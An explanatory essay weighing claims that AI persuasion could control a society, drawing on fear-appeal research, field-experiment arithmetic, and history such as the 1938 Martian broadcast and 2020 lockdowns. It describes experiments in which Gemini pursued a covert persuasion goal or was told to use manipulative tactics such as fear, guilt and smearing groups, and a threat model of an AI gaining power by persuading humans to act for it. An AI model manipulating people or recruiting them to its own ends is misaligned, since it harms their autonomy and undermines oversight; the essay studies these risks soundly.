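# Fear, Inducement and AI Persuasion: Judging Claims That a Society Could Be Controlled

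## What a claim of control says and how to test it

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe, want or do through communication such as written messages, videos or chatbot conversations. Advertisers, campaigners and governments had the same aim long before AI existed. Some technologists have recently predicted that AI will become so good at persuasion that whoever commands it could steer, or even control, a whole society.

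Two of the best-known predictions come from people who run AI companies. On 25 October 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on social media that he expected AI to achieve "superhuman persuasion" long before it surpassed people in general intelligence, and that this might have strange results. On 19 October 2026 Elon Musk, founder of xAI, wrote that many people would get "one-shotted" (gaming slang for being beaten with a single blow) by super-persuasive superintelligences and that he might be one of them. Neither post included evidence. Fox News noted that Altman did not explain what the strange results might be. According to EconoTimes' *Elon Musk Says Many Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super Intelligences* (2026), Musk neither defined "one-shotted" nor gave an example of it happening to anyone.

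Both posts concern how easily an AI could win over a person who is listening to it. A claim about a whole society needs a further step, which Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, stated in the newsletter Import AI (2026): "if AI can out-persuade us, those who control AI can change society". The researchers whose work Clark was discussing were more guarded. They wrote that such AI could consolidate influence among the already powerful, but that cheap persuasion could also help small charities, grassroots activists and people without a lawyer compete with richer rivals.

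Controlling a society means getting most of its population, over a sustained period, to accept or do what they would otherwise refuse. Influence is weaker and includes any measurable shift. People often cite evidence of influence as evidence of control, so it helps to establish first whether a claim is about influence or control.

### Four claims of rising strength

The most modest claim is that persuasive AI could tip a close vote. In a referendum heading for 50.2% to 49.8%, slightly more than 0.2% of voters would have to switch sides. Anyone making this claim has to show a net shift larger than the margin, among people who actually vote, after subtracting the effect of the other side's campaign and AI. Because ballots are secret, the best evidence would come from a trial that randomly assigned whole precincts to receive the messages or not, then compared the official counts. A tipped election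 can have enormous consequences, but it counts as influence rather than control because voters can still reverse it next time.

Moving majority opinion on an issue takes more. Support for a policy might have to rise from 40% to 55% of the whole population and stay there for months. Polls taken before and after a campaign cannot show whether the AI caused the change, because wars, recessions and party leaders also move opinion. Testing the claim requires repeated measurements of both people who got the AI's messages and similar people who did not.

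Control in the full sense requires at least lasting compliance, such as people informing on their neighbours or giving up a right they would otherwise have defended. Opinion polls cannot establish this. The evidence must show that people continue to do something that involves a sacrifice, provide some reason to think they would have refused without the persuasion, and rule out fines, payments or the police as the cause.

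The most far-reaching claim is that an AI system could itself gain power by persuading people. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a deliberate version, in which an AI that cannot yet act in the world on its own convinces humans to act for it. Altman described an accidental version in a Conversations with Tyler interview, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). He imagined the whole world talking to a single model that subtly convinces everyone of something, with no intention behind it. The interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, replied that as a professor he finds people pretty hard to persuade.

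These two versions call for different tests. To support the deliberate version, researchers would have to find a system that tries to win people over to goals nobody gave it, and that succeeds with people who hold something valuable, such as passwords, money or authority. To test the accidental version, they would look at whether regular users of one model move towards its views over months or years, while the views of comparable people who use another model, or none, stay the same.

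OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a plan for tracking dangerous capabilities, ranked the persuasiveness of models in four levels, with thresholds the company described as speculative. A "low" model is about as persuasive as a low-quality article, and a "medium" one matches an ordinary op-ed or a conversation with a typical stranger. A "high" model is as effective as a "country-wide change agent", enough to affect elections dramatically. A "critical" model could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest, and OpenAI called that "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". The framework has a gap that appears in many claims of control. It defines each level by how well a message works on somebody who reads or hears it, but the conclusion about nation-states assumes that the population will read or hear it. OpenAI did argue that models would make persuasive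 content almost free to produce, but that doesn't ensure that people will read it.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the company would handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. A critic objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the company's concerns about persuasion were "mundane and reversible", and that the threat would not stay that way.

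### Persuasion and its neighbours

People arguing about control often confuse several different ways of getting others to do things. A mother who wants her son to wear a cycle helmet could try any of five. If she shows him the accident figures and argues the point, she is persuading him. If she invents a story about an injured classmate, she is manipulating him, since the lie works by keeping him from judging the matter properly. If she describes the head injury he risks without a helmet, she is making a fear appeal. If she offers him ten pounds for every week he wears it, she is using an inducement. If she locks up the bicycle until he puts the helmet on, she is coercing him.

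Researchers define persuasion and manipulation differently. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats persuasion as any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. Manipulation is the part of persuasion that bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason, and deception is a special case of manipulation. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) reserves the word persuasion for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, which excludes manipulation. The broader usage fits the experiments better, because a study that records whether people's views changed often cannot show whether reasons or tricks changed them. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" for this reason. A fear appeal is manipulation if it invents a danger,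 but not if it is an honest warning, which leaves the listener's judgement intact.

Inducement and coercion change what happens to a person who complies or refuses, without necessarily changing the person's opinion. Somebody also has to fund the reward or enforce the penalty. If a government fines people for leaving home and they stay in, we can't infer from their obedience that its posters persuaded them. An AI system can announce a fine to millions of people, but the threat depends on courts and police to enforce it.

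### Reading the numbers

Suppose a city is about to vote on a new tram line, and researchers want to know whether a chatbot can raise support for it. They begin with a survey experiment, randomly assigning half of 2,000 paid participants to discuss the tram with a chatbot that argues in favour and the other half to chat with it about cooking. Afterwards, 48% of the tram group support the line, compared with 40% of the cooking group. The effect is 8 percentage points. A newspaper could truthfully call the same result a 20% rise, since 8 is a fifth of 40, so it helps to check which figure a report gives.

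The researchers also have everyone rate the tram from 0 to 100. The tram group averages 53 and the cooking group 47, a difference of 6 points on the scale, not 6 percentage points. An average can rise without anyone changing sides, for instance if firm opponents move from 10 to 16. To compare the result with a study that used a five-point scale, the researchers divide the difference by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out people's answers are. If the standard deviation is 30, the effect is 6 ÷ 30, or 0.2 standard deviations.

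Paid participants have agreed to listen, so the team runs a field experiment to learn what happens in people's ordinary lives. It takes 20,000 names from the electoral register, picks half at random, texts those people a link to the chatbot and leaves the others alone. Only 500 of the 10,000 start a conversation. If each conversation works as well as it did in the survey experiment, support across the 10,000 rises by 5% of 8 points, or 0.4 points. This average over everyone assigned to get the message, including the 9,500 who ignored it, is the intention-to-treat effect.

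Counting people who never opened the link avoids a selection bias. Those who tap on a message about trams probably liked trams to begin with, so comparing them with everyone else would credit the chatbot with opinions they already held. The effect is 8 points on a listener and 0.4 points on the population. A claim about a society needs the population figure, but press reports of survey experiments nearly always give the figure for listeners.

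Small effects are also hard to detect. With 10,000 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 1.4 points either way, so the team could not tell an effect of 0.4 points from no effect at all. It would need roughly 115,000 people in each group to bring the margin down to 0.4 points. A field experiment that finds no significant effect may therefore have missed a shift large enough to decide a close vote, though it can rule out the large shifts that control would require.

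Most experts expect effects to shrink a lot between the two kinds of study, but nobody knows precisely how much. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how the effect of a campaign video in a survey experiment would carry over to YouTube advertisements that viewers cannot skip. The median answer was that the real effect would be about 14% as large, and individual answers ranged from 1% to 60%.

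### The chain from message to control

For persuasion to move a society, people have to receive the message, accept it, keep the new view when they hear the other side, and act on it. For the larger claims, they also have to act together. The first two steps come from the political scientist John Zaller, whose book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) explains how political messages change public opinion. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, his review of the book, Zaller (2012) says he took this two-step idea from earlier studies and judges that the core model still holds.

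The handout *John Zaller's RAS Model* lists the model's four rules (RAS stands for receive, accept, sample). People who are more engaged with an issue are more likely to come across messages about it and to understand them. People resist arguments that clash with their leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the clash. Whatever they have thought about recently comes to mind most easily. When a pollster asks for their opinion, they average over whatever is in their mind at that moment.

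The people easiest to reach tend to be the hardest to convince, so multiplying average reach by average acceptance can overstate how many people a message persuades. Suppose a population has two equal halves. In the attentive half, 80% receive a message and 5% of those accept it. In the inattentive half, only 10% receive it, but 40% of those accept it. Each half contributes 2% of the total population, so 4% change their minds. A survey experiment that made everybody listen would find an average acceptance of 22.5%. Multiplying that by the average reach of 45% gives about 10%, two and a half times the actual figure.

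The rules about memory bear on whether a new view lasts. Someone who answers a survey straight after talking to a chatbot still has its arguments fresh in mind, so the first measurement is likely to show the largest effect. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, a conversation with a chatbot raised support by about 13 percentage points for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state tuition at state colleges. Five weeks later, about 5 points remained. Outside an experiment, people also hear opposing messages. *Information, Values, and Opinion* (Zaller 1991) extended the model to two opposing flows of messages, where the result depends on the balance between them.

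Zaller came to think he had overrated the importance of the kind of opinion his 1992 book explained. Later research by the political scientist Gabriel Lenz gave strong evidence that party leaders can change their followers' opinions on major issues, but that followers give these adopted opinions little weight when they vote. In Zaller's words, they "parrot the party line, but do not vote it". If the same holds for opinions adopted from a chatbot, even a large and lasting change in opinion polls might have little political effect.

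Each link passes on only a fraction of what reaches it, so the fractions multiply. Suppose the city holding the tram vote has a million adults, and 5% of them (50,000) talk to the chatbot. If 8% of those (4,000) come to favour the tram, half of the converts (2,000) still favour it on polling day, and 60% of these turn out, the result is 1,200 votes. The table starts with this case, then gives three in which a single link improves and one in which every link except reach is perfect.

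| Case | Receive | Accept | Keep | Vote | Votes gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 8% | 50% | 60% | 1,200 |
| Chatbot twice as persuasive | 5% | 16% | 50% | 60% | 2,400 |
| Chatbot convinces every listener | 5% | 100% | 50% | 60% | 15,000 |
| Every adult listens | 100% | 8% | 50% | 60% | 24,000 |
| Every link perfect except reach | 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50,000 |

However good its arguments become, the chatbot can persuade at most 50,000 people, because only 50,000 are listening. Most news about AI persuasion concerns the second link, acceptance. AI has outdone expert human persuaders in experiments, which strengthens acceptance but does not extend reach. Even so, the starting figures could decide a close vote. If 600,000 people vote and the 1,200 would otherwise have voted against the tram line, the margin moves by 2,400 votes, or 0.4 percentage points. That is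 enough to save a line that was about to lose by 50.1% to 49.9%. These figures make the modest claim plausible, but they leave the chatbot hundreds of thousands of people short of persuading a majority.

Chen and colleagues did a calculation of this sort with real figures. They ran an advertisement on Meta, the company that owns Facebook, offering people a dollar to talk to a political chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw it, 73 (0.9%) had a conversation in which they wrote at least two messages. Applying the 5-point lasting effect, the team estimated that showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes, or about one vote for every 2,300 people reached. This estimate is generous in some respects, because it counts every changed opinion as a vote and assumes that people who answer an advertisement respond as strongly as paid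 survey participants.

The multiplication does not work for collective action. Votes add up, so 1,200 of them count even if the voters have never heard of one another. But whether people join a strike or defy a curfew depends on what they expect others to do, so a small change in private opinion may have no effect or may set off a much larger change.

The fractions at the other links can also rise together, which is the most serious reason to distrust a low estimate. People who are persuaded may talk to their friends and so extend the AI's reach. A far more persuasive AI, of the kind Altman and Musk have in mind, might hold attention for longer and change views more lastingly, which would raise several fractions at once. If the claim is that an AI could win over a few engineers or officials, the AI doesn't need mass reach, since it may already be talking to them every day. The claim then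 depends on acceptance by people who may have training, colleagues to consult and good reason to be suspicious.

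## How far frightening messages persuade

Fear appeals are messages that warn of the harm that will follow if people ignore the advice. Psychologists have tested them on volunteers for more than seventy years, so there is far more evidence about persuasion by fear than about persuasion by AI. Nearly all the evidence on fear concerns people who have already received the message.

*Effects of Fear-Arousing Communications* (1953), by Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach, reports one of the earliest tests, which is still among the most cited. Janis and Feshbach divided 200 first-year students at a Connecticut high school into four groups. Three groups heard versions of an illustrated 15-minute lecture on dental hygiene, all with the same advice about brushing, and the fourth heard a lecture about the eye. The mildest dental lecture mentioned cavities in neutral terms, while the most frightening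 showed pictures of diseased gums and warned of paralysis, kidney damage and blindness. A week later the students reported how they were brushing their teeth. After the mildest lecture, 50% had moved closer to the advice and 14% further from it, a net gain of 36%. The net gain was 22% after the middle version and 8% after the most frightening one.

The frightening lecture did less good than the mild one but no worse than no dental lecture at all, so this result doesn't prove that fear backfires, though people often cite it as proof. In the group that heard about the eye, 22% improved and 22% got worse, so students' reports changed in both directions without any dental advice. Janis and Feshbach suggested that badly frightened listeners defend themselves by tuning out the message or finding fault with it.

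### Threat and efficacy

Later theorists tried to predict when people would act on a warning and when they would shut it out. The best-known answer is the extended parallel process model, which the communication scholar Kim Witte published in 1992. In this model, people first judge the threat and then judge efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action works and whether they can take it.

Suppose a family gets a letter warning that their water pipes may be made of lead. They first judge how serious lead poisoning is and how likely it is that their own pipes contain lead. If the danger seems trivial or unlikely, they throw the letter away. If it seems serious and likely, they become frightened and consider whether a filter would remove the lead and whether they could afford and install one.

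A family that answers yes to both will probably buy the filter. Witte called this danger control, because they are dealing with the danger itself. If the only remedy is new plumbing that they can't afford, they may deal with their fear instead, by deciding that the council is exaggerating or by refusing to think about the pipes. This is fear control, and *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* lists its usual forms as avoidance, rejecting the message, playing down the threat and defensive thinking.

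In *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), Witte and Mike Allen pooled the experiments then available. Strong fear combined with a convincing remedy produced the most behaviour change, and strong fear with a weak remedy produced the most defensive responses. If the model is right, anyone hoping to steer people through fear also has to offer them something they can do and believe will work. That is easy when people are asked to buy a filter but harder when they are asked to make a large sacrifice, which is the kind of request that matters for control.

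### What the pooled experiments found

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), the largest synthesis of experiments on frightening messages, is a meta-analysis covering 248 samples and 27,372 people. In each experiment, one group received a frightening message, and a comparison group received a less frightening message, a neutral one or none. The researchers combined whatever each experiment had measured (attitudes, intentions or behaviour) into a single score. On average, the groups given the frightening message scored 0.29 standard deviations closer to its advice, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.35.

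Some accounts give the average as 0.27, a figure from Tannenbaum (2015), a dissertation on the same samples. The dissertation used a method that assumes the true effect is the same in every study. The published article's method allows the true effect to differ between studies, which suits these experiments better because their results varied far more than chance would explain.

The two figures mean almost the same thing in practice. A random person from the frightened group will score higher than a random person from the comparison group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect. If 40% of people would get a vaccination without the message, and willingness follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.29 would raise that to about 51%.

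The University of Illinois press release *There is something to fear* (2015) made the effect sound larger. In it, Dolores Albarracín, the senior researcher, called the change "significant though small" but added that a fear appeal "more than doubles the probability of change". An effect of 0.29 standard deviations doubles the share of people who act only if very few would have acted otherwise, as in a rise from 1% to 2%. A reader who took the doubling as a general rule would expect the 40% in the vaccination example to become 80%.

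The messages also frightened people much more than they persuaded them. In the 71 samples where researchers asked participants how afraid they felt, the messages raised fear by one standard deviation but moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by only 0.30 standard deviations. Even if AI could terrify a population, it would not follow that people would do as they were told.

Tannenbaum and colleagues also compared different kinds of message, request and audience:

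| Feature | Average effect with it | Average effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Message says the remedy works or that people can manage it | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Message stresses both how bad the harm is and the listener's own risk | 0.39 | 0.12 (stresses neither) |
| Message asks for a single action, such as a vaccination | 0.43 | 0.21 (repeated action, such as exercise) |

The effect rose by about 0.03 for every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of women in the audience. More fear did not help beyond a certain point. In the 21 samples that included both a moderate and a highly frightening message, the difference in effect was close to zero (−0.05). This does not support Janis and Feshbach's idea that too much fear puts people off, although the margin of error was wide enough to allow for a modest effect in either direction.

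The difference in how well frightening messages prompt single and repeated actions matters for claims about control, because control requires people to keep complying. However, nobody randomly assigned which experiments asked for a single action, such as vaccination, and which asked for a repeated one, such as regular exercise, so the two kinds of study may differ in other ways.

Well over half of the samples consisted of university students, for whom the average effect was 0.34. In the 45 samples from the general population it was 0.14, which lowers the 58% to about 54%. The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to chance, but the lower figure is safer to use for a whole society. About four in five samples also concerned health, where the advice usually served the listener's own interests. If students agree to use sunscreen after a frightening film, that is weak evidence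 that fear could make people inform on their neighbours.

### The dispute over backfire and behaviour

Other researchers think these averages overstate how well fear works. In *Threatening communication*, Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured what people did, not just what they thought or intended. Six studies qualified. In these, threat and efficacy each changed behaviour only when the other was high, threat by 0.31 standard deviations and efficacy by 0.71. Peters and colleagues concluded that campaigners should use threats only if pilot studies show that the campaign raises efficacy.

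This seems to contradict Tannenbaum and colleagues, who found that fear appeals with no statement about efficacy still worked, though less well. The knowledge people bring to a message may partly explain this. Readers of a leaflet about car crashes that never mentions seat belts may already know that seat belts work and how to fasten one. Efficacy is low only if the audience doubts the remedy, and leaving out a reassuring sentence doesn't necessarily create doubt.

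Smerecnik and Ruiter (2010) tested two versions of a message about HIV. One said that condoms prevent infection, and the other cast doubt on this by saying that infection was possible even with a condom. Tannenbaum and colleagues calculated that fear raised people's intentions by 0.76 standard deviations with the first version and lowered them by 0.19 with the second. Each figure is based on only 30 people, so the sizes are unreliable, but the pattern fits Witte's model.

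In *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) examined whether frightening messages persuade more when they say that the remedy works or that people are capable of carrying it out. They pooled 158 comparisons, covering 19,736 people, that measured intentions or behaviour rather than attitudes. The overall effect was 0.31. It averaged 0.35 for messages that said the remedy works and 0.18 for those that did not. Telling people that they were capable of taking the action made no detectable difference, but this finding is weaker than it looks because only one experiment varied the two kinds of reassurance independently.

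Bigsby and Albarracín's review shares many experiments with the 2015 review by Tannenbaum and colleagues, and Albarracín worked on both, so its overall figure does not independently confirm the earlier result. The newer review does show how much the effect may depend on the subject. The average effect was 0.55 for cancer and 0.52 for vaccines, other diseases and weight, but 0.13 for driving and 0.06 for the environment. Tannenbaum and colleagues had found a higher figure of 0.24 for environmental and social topics, and no clear differences between subjects. Political messages are closer to environmental ones than to those about cancer, so applying the health figures to them would be risky.

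The argument over whether frightening messages backfire is partly about what "backfire" means. If it means that people who got the message ended up further from its advice than people who didn't, Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of message, request or audience for which this happened on average. The closest was a group of 18 samples in which the message mentioned death and advised people to give up something that boosted their self-esteem, such as tanning. The average effect was −0.11, statistically indistinguishable from zero. But backfire can also mean that some listeners become defensive, and an average can hide that, because a warning that persuades 20 people in a hundred and makes 8 more opposed to its advice still improves the average.

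Witte and Allen found both kinds of response, so the two camps are closer than they sound. But the dispute continues. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes how Kok and colleagues revived it in 2018 by arguing that fear appeals work only in very rare cases. Their argument drew seven published replies. Among public bodies, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favour fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective.

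Many experiments measure intentions but not behaviour, which is a more serious weakness if the question is about control. Ticking a box to say that you plan to be vaccinated takes little effort. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles, 42 of them published between 2020 and 2024. Fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions, with larger effects on attitudes. Only one of the 54 measured whether people got vaccinated. It tested a flipchart about tetanus with and without the frightening material, and found no difference in uptake.

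The evidence is better in the older experiments, some of which recorded behaviour. Tannenbaum and colleagues found a clear effect on behaviour (confidence interval 0.24 to 0.63) when a message stressed both the severity of the harm and the listener's own risk. When it stressed only severity, attitudes and intentions improved, but the effect on behaviour was uncertain (−0.08 to 0.42). But much of this behaviour was self-reported, and people who have just been told how they ought to act may exaggerate how well they did.

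Charles Dorison and colleagues tested two wordings of COVID-19 health advice on 15,929 people in 84 countries (*In COVID-19 Health Messaging, Loss Framing Increases Anxiety with Little-to-No Concomitant Benefits*, 2022). Some people read that following the advice could protect them and others, while the rest read that not following it could endanger them and others. The second wording made people more anxious but had little or no effect on their intentions, their views on policy or their interest in learning more.

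The study compared two wordings of the same advice, so it didn't test whether a vivid warning works better than no warning. It also took place in 2020, when few people anywhere needed to be told that COVID-19 was dangerous. But it does show, in a far broader sample than American students, that a message can raise anxiety without making people more compliant.

Messages that don't rely on fear can have small effects too. Grimani, Antonopoulou and colleagues (2026) combined 21 randomised trials of messages about preventing respiratory infections. Appeals to concern for others, especially loved ones, had an effect of 0.09 standard deviations, which means someone who got the message would outscore someone who didn't between 52% and 53% of the time. The team had low confidence in this estimate, and it isn't a direct comparison with frightening messages.

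### Fear in an AI's conversations

All of these experiments used fixed messages such as leaflets, films and lectures. A chatbot can ask why someone feels unable to act and suggest a way round the problem, so in principle it could supply the efficacy that a leaflet lacks. It can also exaggerate a danger to suit the listener. In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the most detailed study so far of how a chatbot behaves when it has a hidden aim, and they included fear among the tactics they counted.

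Researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Each person considered a public policy, a choice between a safe and a risky investment fund, or a choice between two food supplements. They first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three groups. One group read cards with arguments that favoured one side. Another talked to Gemini, which had a covert goal of winning them over to one side but was told not to deceive them or make things up. The third also talked to Gemini, but the researchers had explicitly told it to use manipulative tactics.

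Afterwards the participants gave their view again and faced two tests of whether they would act on it. In the policy study, the researchers asked whether they would sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaigning charity. In the other two studies, they could ask to speak to an adviser and could stake or spend bonus money on their choice. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, which the participants learned only at the end.

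The table shows the share of participants with each outcome, calculated from the study's counts. "Switched sides" covers only people who began on the opposite side from the one being promoted. "View strengthened" covers everyone else, and counts those who moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale.

| Topic and outcome | Cards | AI with covert goal | AI told to manipulate |
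|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: view strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: would sign petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated bonus | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: view strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
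| Health: view strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: asked for adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: spent bonus on supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Gemini was most effective on finance, where it changed many more minds than the cards did. The participants had no stake in the invented funds, which may have made them easier to persuade. On policy, Gemini also beat the cards at changing views and at getting people to say they would sign, but the 3-point gap in donations could be due to chance. On health, it had little advantage over the cards, and the version with only a covert goal strengthened people's views less often than the cards did. The researchers suspect that safety training made the model dull on medical subjects, and participants did rate it as less helpful and more repetitive there.

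The cards were one-sided too, so the table shows how much better the AI did than written arguments, not how it did compared with nothing. Moving from 49 to 51 counts as switching sides. The petition always matched the participant's final view, so more people ending up on the AI's side would by itself produce more signatures for that side. When the AI was told to manipulate, the share of people who switched sides on policy rose from 31% to 49%. The study reports its effects as odds ratios, so this rise appears as 2.1, which doesn't mean that twice as many people switched.

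Results also varied between countries, mostly between India and the other two. On policy and health, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their views but more likely to commit to action or spend money. An estimate from American volunteers may therefore be wrong for other societies, possibly in different directions for opinions and actions.

The researchers had another AI model check each of Gemini's replies in the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues. These included appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false urgency, blaming or smearing another group ("othering and maligning") and casting doubt on the people and institutions around the listener. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was given only the covert goal. Appeals to fear were among the most common cues in both groups.

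Telling Gemini to manipulate people on policy made replies with manipulative cues more than three times as common, but the two AI groups did not differ significantly on any of the four policy outcomes. Because the researchers assigned people to these groups at random, this is fairly good evidence that the tactics together added little to Gemini's persuasiveness on policy. It doesn't isolate the effect of fear, since a tactic that helped and one that backfired could have cancelled out. On health, the instruction to manipulate clearly helped, raising the share of people who switched sides from 41% to 55%. The researchers didn't count cues in the health conversations, so whether fear contributed is unknown.

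The researchers then looked at individual cues in the policy conversations. People were less likely to change their views or act as Gemini urged when it had appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to change their views when it had smeared another group or cast doubt on their surroundings. These results don't show that fear weakens an AI's arguments, because nobody randomly assigned the cues. Gemini determined when to use them, and it may well have turned to fear when a conversation was going badly.

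An invented example shows how misleading this could be. Suppose 100 participants are open-minded and 100 are stubborn, and an appeal to fear really raises everyone's chance of being persuaded by 5 percentage points, from 50% to 55% for the open-minded and from 10% to 15% for the stubborn. The AI uses the appeal on 20 of the open-minded and 80 of the stubborn, because the stubborn keep arguing.

| | Frightened | Persuaded | Not frightened | Persuaded |
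|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-minded | 20 | 11 | 80 | 40 |
| Stubborn | 80 | 12 | 20 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 23 | 100 | 42 |

Only 23% of the frightened people change their minds, compared with 42% of the rest. Fear appears to cut persuasion almost in half, even though in this example it makes every person easier to persuade. The same problem affects the cues that were associated with more belief change. For example, Gemini may have smeared an opposing group mainly when talking to people who already disliked that group.

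Measurement problems add to the uncertainty. The AI judge agreed with experts on about 95% of clear-cut cases, but with human raters on only 57% of a harder set. Akbulut and colleagues also tested many combinations of cue and outcome without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the links may be due to chance. They defined an appeal to fear as exaggerating a real danger or inventing one, so an accurate warning would not count. Most of the older experiments tested health warnings about real dangers, so the two sets of findings on "fear" can differ without contradicting each other.

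Fear may still have weakened Gemini's case. Under Witte's model, people who hear alarming predictions about a national policy may dismiss them because they can do very little about the policy personally. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign participants to be frightened by the AI or not, then compare everyone in the two groups. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) used a related design, randomly assigning GPT-4.1 to argue about housing policy from facts or from emotion, although its main purpose was to test a warning about AI persuasion. A trial of fear would need to record what people do as well as what they think, because in the petition experiments of *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the tactics that changed attitudes were not the ones that produced signatures.

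## How far fear changes what a whole population does

People get their fears from many sources at once, including the news, their neighbours and what they see for themselves. Populations sometimes change their behaviour far more than you would expect from the small average effect of fear appeals in experiments. In the spring of 2020, for example, visits to American businesses fell by about 60% in six weeks.

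Fear of a punisher, such as a government that jails its opponents, comes much closer to control than fear of a danger, such as a virus. People who keep quiet to avoid arrest are giving up something they wanted to do, whereas people who avoid a virus are looking after their own interests and might do the same if nobody told them to.

### The Martian panic of 1938

The most famous story of a frightened population is largely a myth. On 30 October 1938 the American network CBS broadcast Orson Welles's radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, which used simulated news reports to describe Martians landing in New Jersey and advancing on New York. The BBC's *The Halloween myth of the War of the Worlds panic* explains that the format was convincing because real bulletins about the war scare in Europe had often interrupted programmes in the months before. The next day's newspapers reported mass hysteria.

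In 1940 the Princeton psychologist Hadley Cantril published *The Invasion from Mars*, which textbooks still cite as evidence that a broadcast can throw a country into panic. The story has lasted outside textbooks too, and WNYC's *75 Years Ago, 'War Of The Worlds' Started A Panic* quotes a Radiolab episode that described a million people, some of whom ran out of their homes.

Two media scholars, Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow, disputed this account in Slate (2013). On the night of the play, a ratings company telephoned 5,000 households and asked what they were listening to. About 2% named the play or something like it, and nobody reported listening to a news broadcast. Pooley and Socolow blamed the account on newspapers, which, in Poynter's summary of their argument, had reason to fear radio's growing power.

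The survey is strong evidence against a mass panic. If a million people had mistaken the play for news, they would have filled at least 250,000 of the country's roughly 35 million households, and the callers should have reached about 35 of those homes. The survey is weaker evidence for Pooley and Socolow's further claim that almost nobody was fooled. Even if the play had fooled listeners in one household in 5,000, or 7,000 households nationwide, a survey of this size could easily have found none of them. It also left out homes without a telephone and could not reach people who had fled. Some listeners certainly panicked. The Daily Beast's *The 'War of the Worlds' Panic Is a Myth* (2015) retells the story of a Manhattan couple who spent their last six dollars on train tickets to escape.

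Cantril's book drew partly on his colleague Herta Herzog's interviews with listeners the play had frightened. These interviews can show why people panicked but not how many did, because Herzog chose people who had been afraid. Her most useful idea was "checking up", which some listeners did by testing the story against other evidence, for instance by trying another station. The book linked this habit to what it called critical ability. For that reason, Pooley and Socolow (2013), in *Checking Up on The Invasion from Mars*, consider the book's account of media influence far subtler than its reputation suggests.

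### Staying home in 2020

COVID-19 was a real danger, and people changed their behaviour on a huge scale. It is hard to tell how much of the change came from fear and how much from the law, because the spread of the virus both frightened people and led governments to order them to stay at home. An analyst who only compares visits to shops with and without an order in force will mistake the effects of fear for effects of the order.

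Goolsbee and Syverson (2020), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, separated the effect of fear from that of stay-at-home orders. They used location data from almost 45 million mobile phones to count visits to 2.25 million American businesses between March and mid-May. A simple comparison suggested that the orders had cut visits by half. They then compared businesses in the same week and the same commuting zone (the area within which people travel to work) but in counties with different rules. For example, Moline and Rock Island in Illinois were under an order, while Davenport and Bettendorf, just across the river in Iowa, were not. Both sides had much the same outbreak and news, so most of any gap between them should be due to the order.

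Legal orders made little difference to how many customers shops lost. Of every 100 customers a shop had in early March, it would have kept about 44 in mid-April without an order and 41 with one. Goolsbee and Syverson write that customer traffic fell by 60 percentage points and that legal restrictions explain only 7 of them. This overstates the orders' share, because the 7 is a percentage of the neighbours' trade after it had already shrunk.

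Other patterns also point to fear of infection. Visits to businesses began to fall before most of the orders took effect, and fell further in counties that reported more deaths. The busiest fifth of businesses in each industry lost over 70% of their visits, while the quietest fifth lost about 45%. When some places lifted their orders, visits rose by only about 5%.

However, "voluntary" here means only that no law required people to stay in. The comparison cancels out influences shared by both sides of a boundary, such as presidential briefings and television coverage. If the order in Illinois alarmed people in Iowa, that alarm also counts as voluntary. The study can therefore separate the effect of fear from that of the law, but it can't show whether the fear was well founded or somebody had stirred it up.

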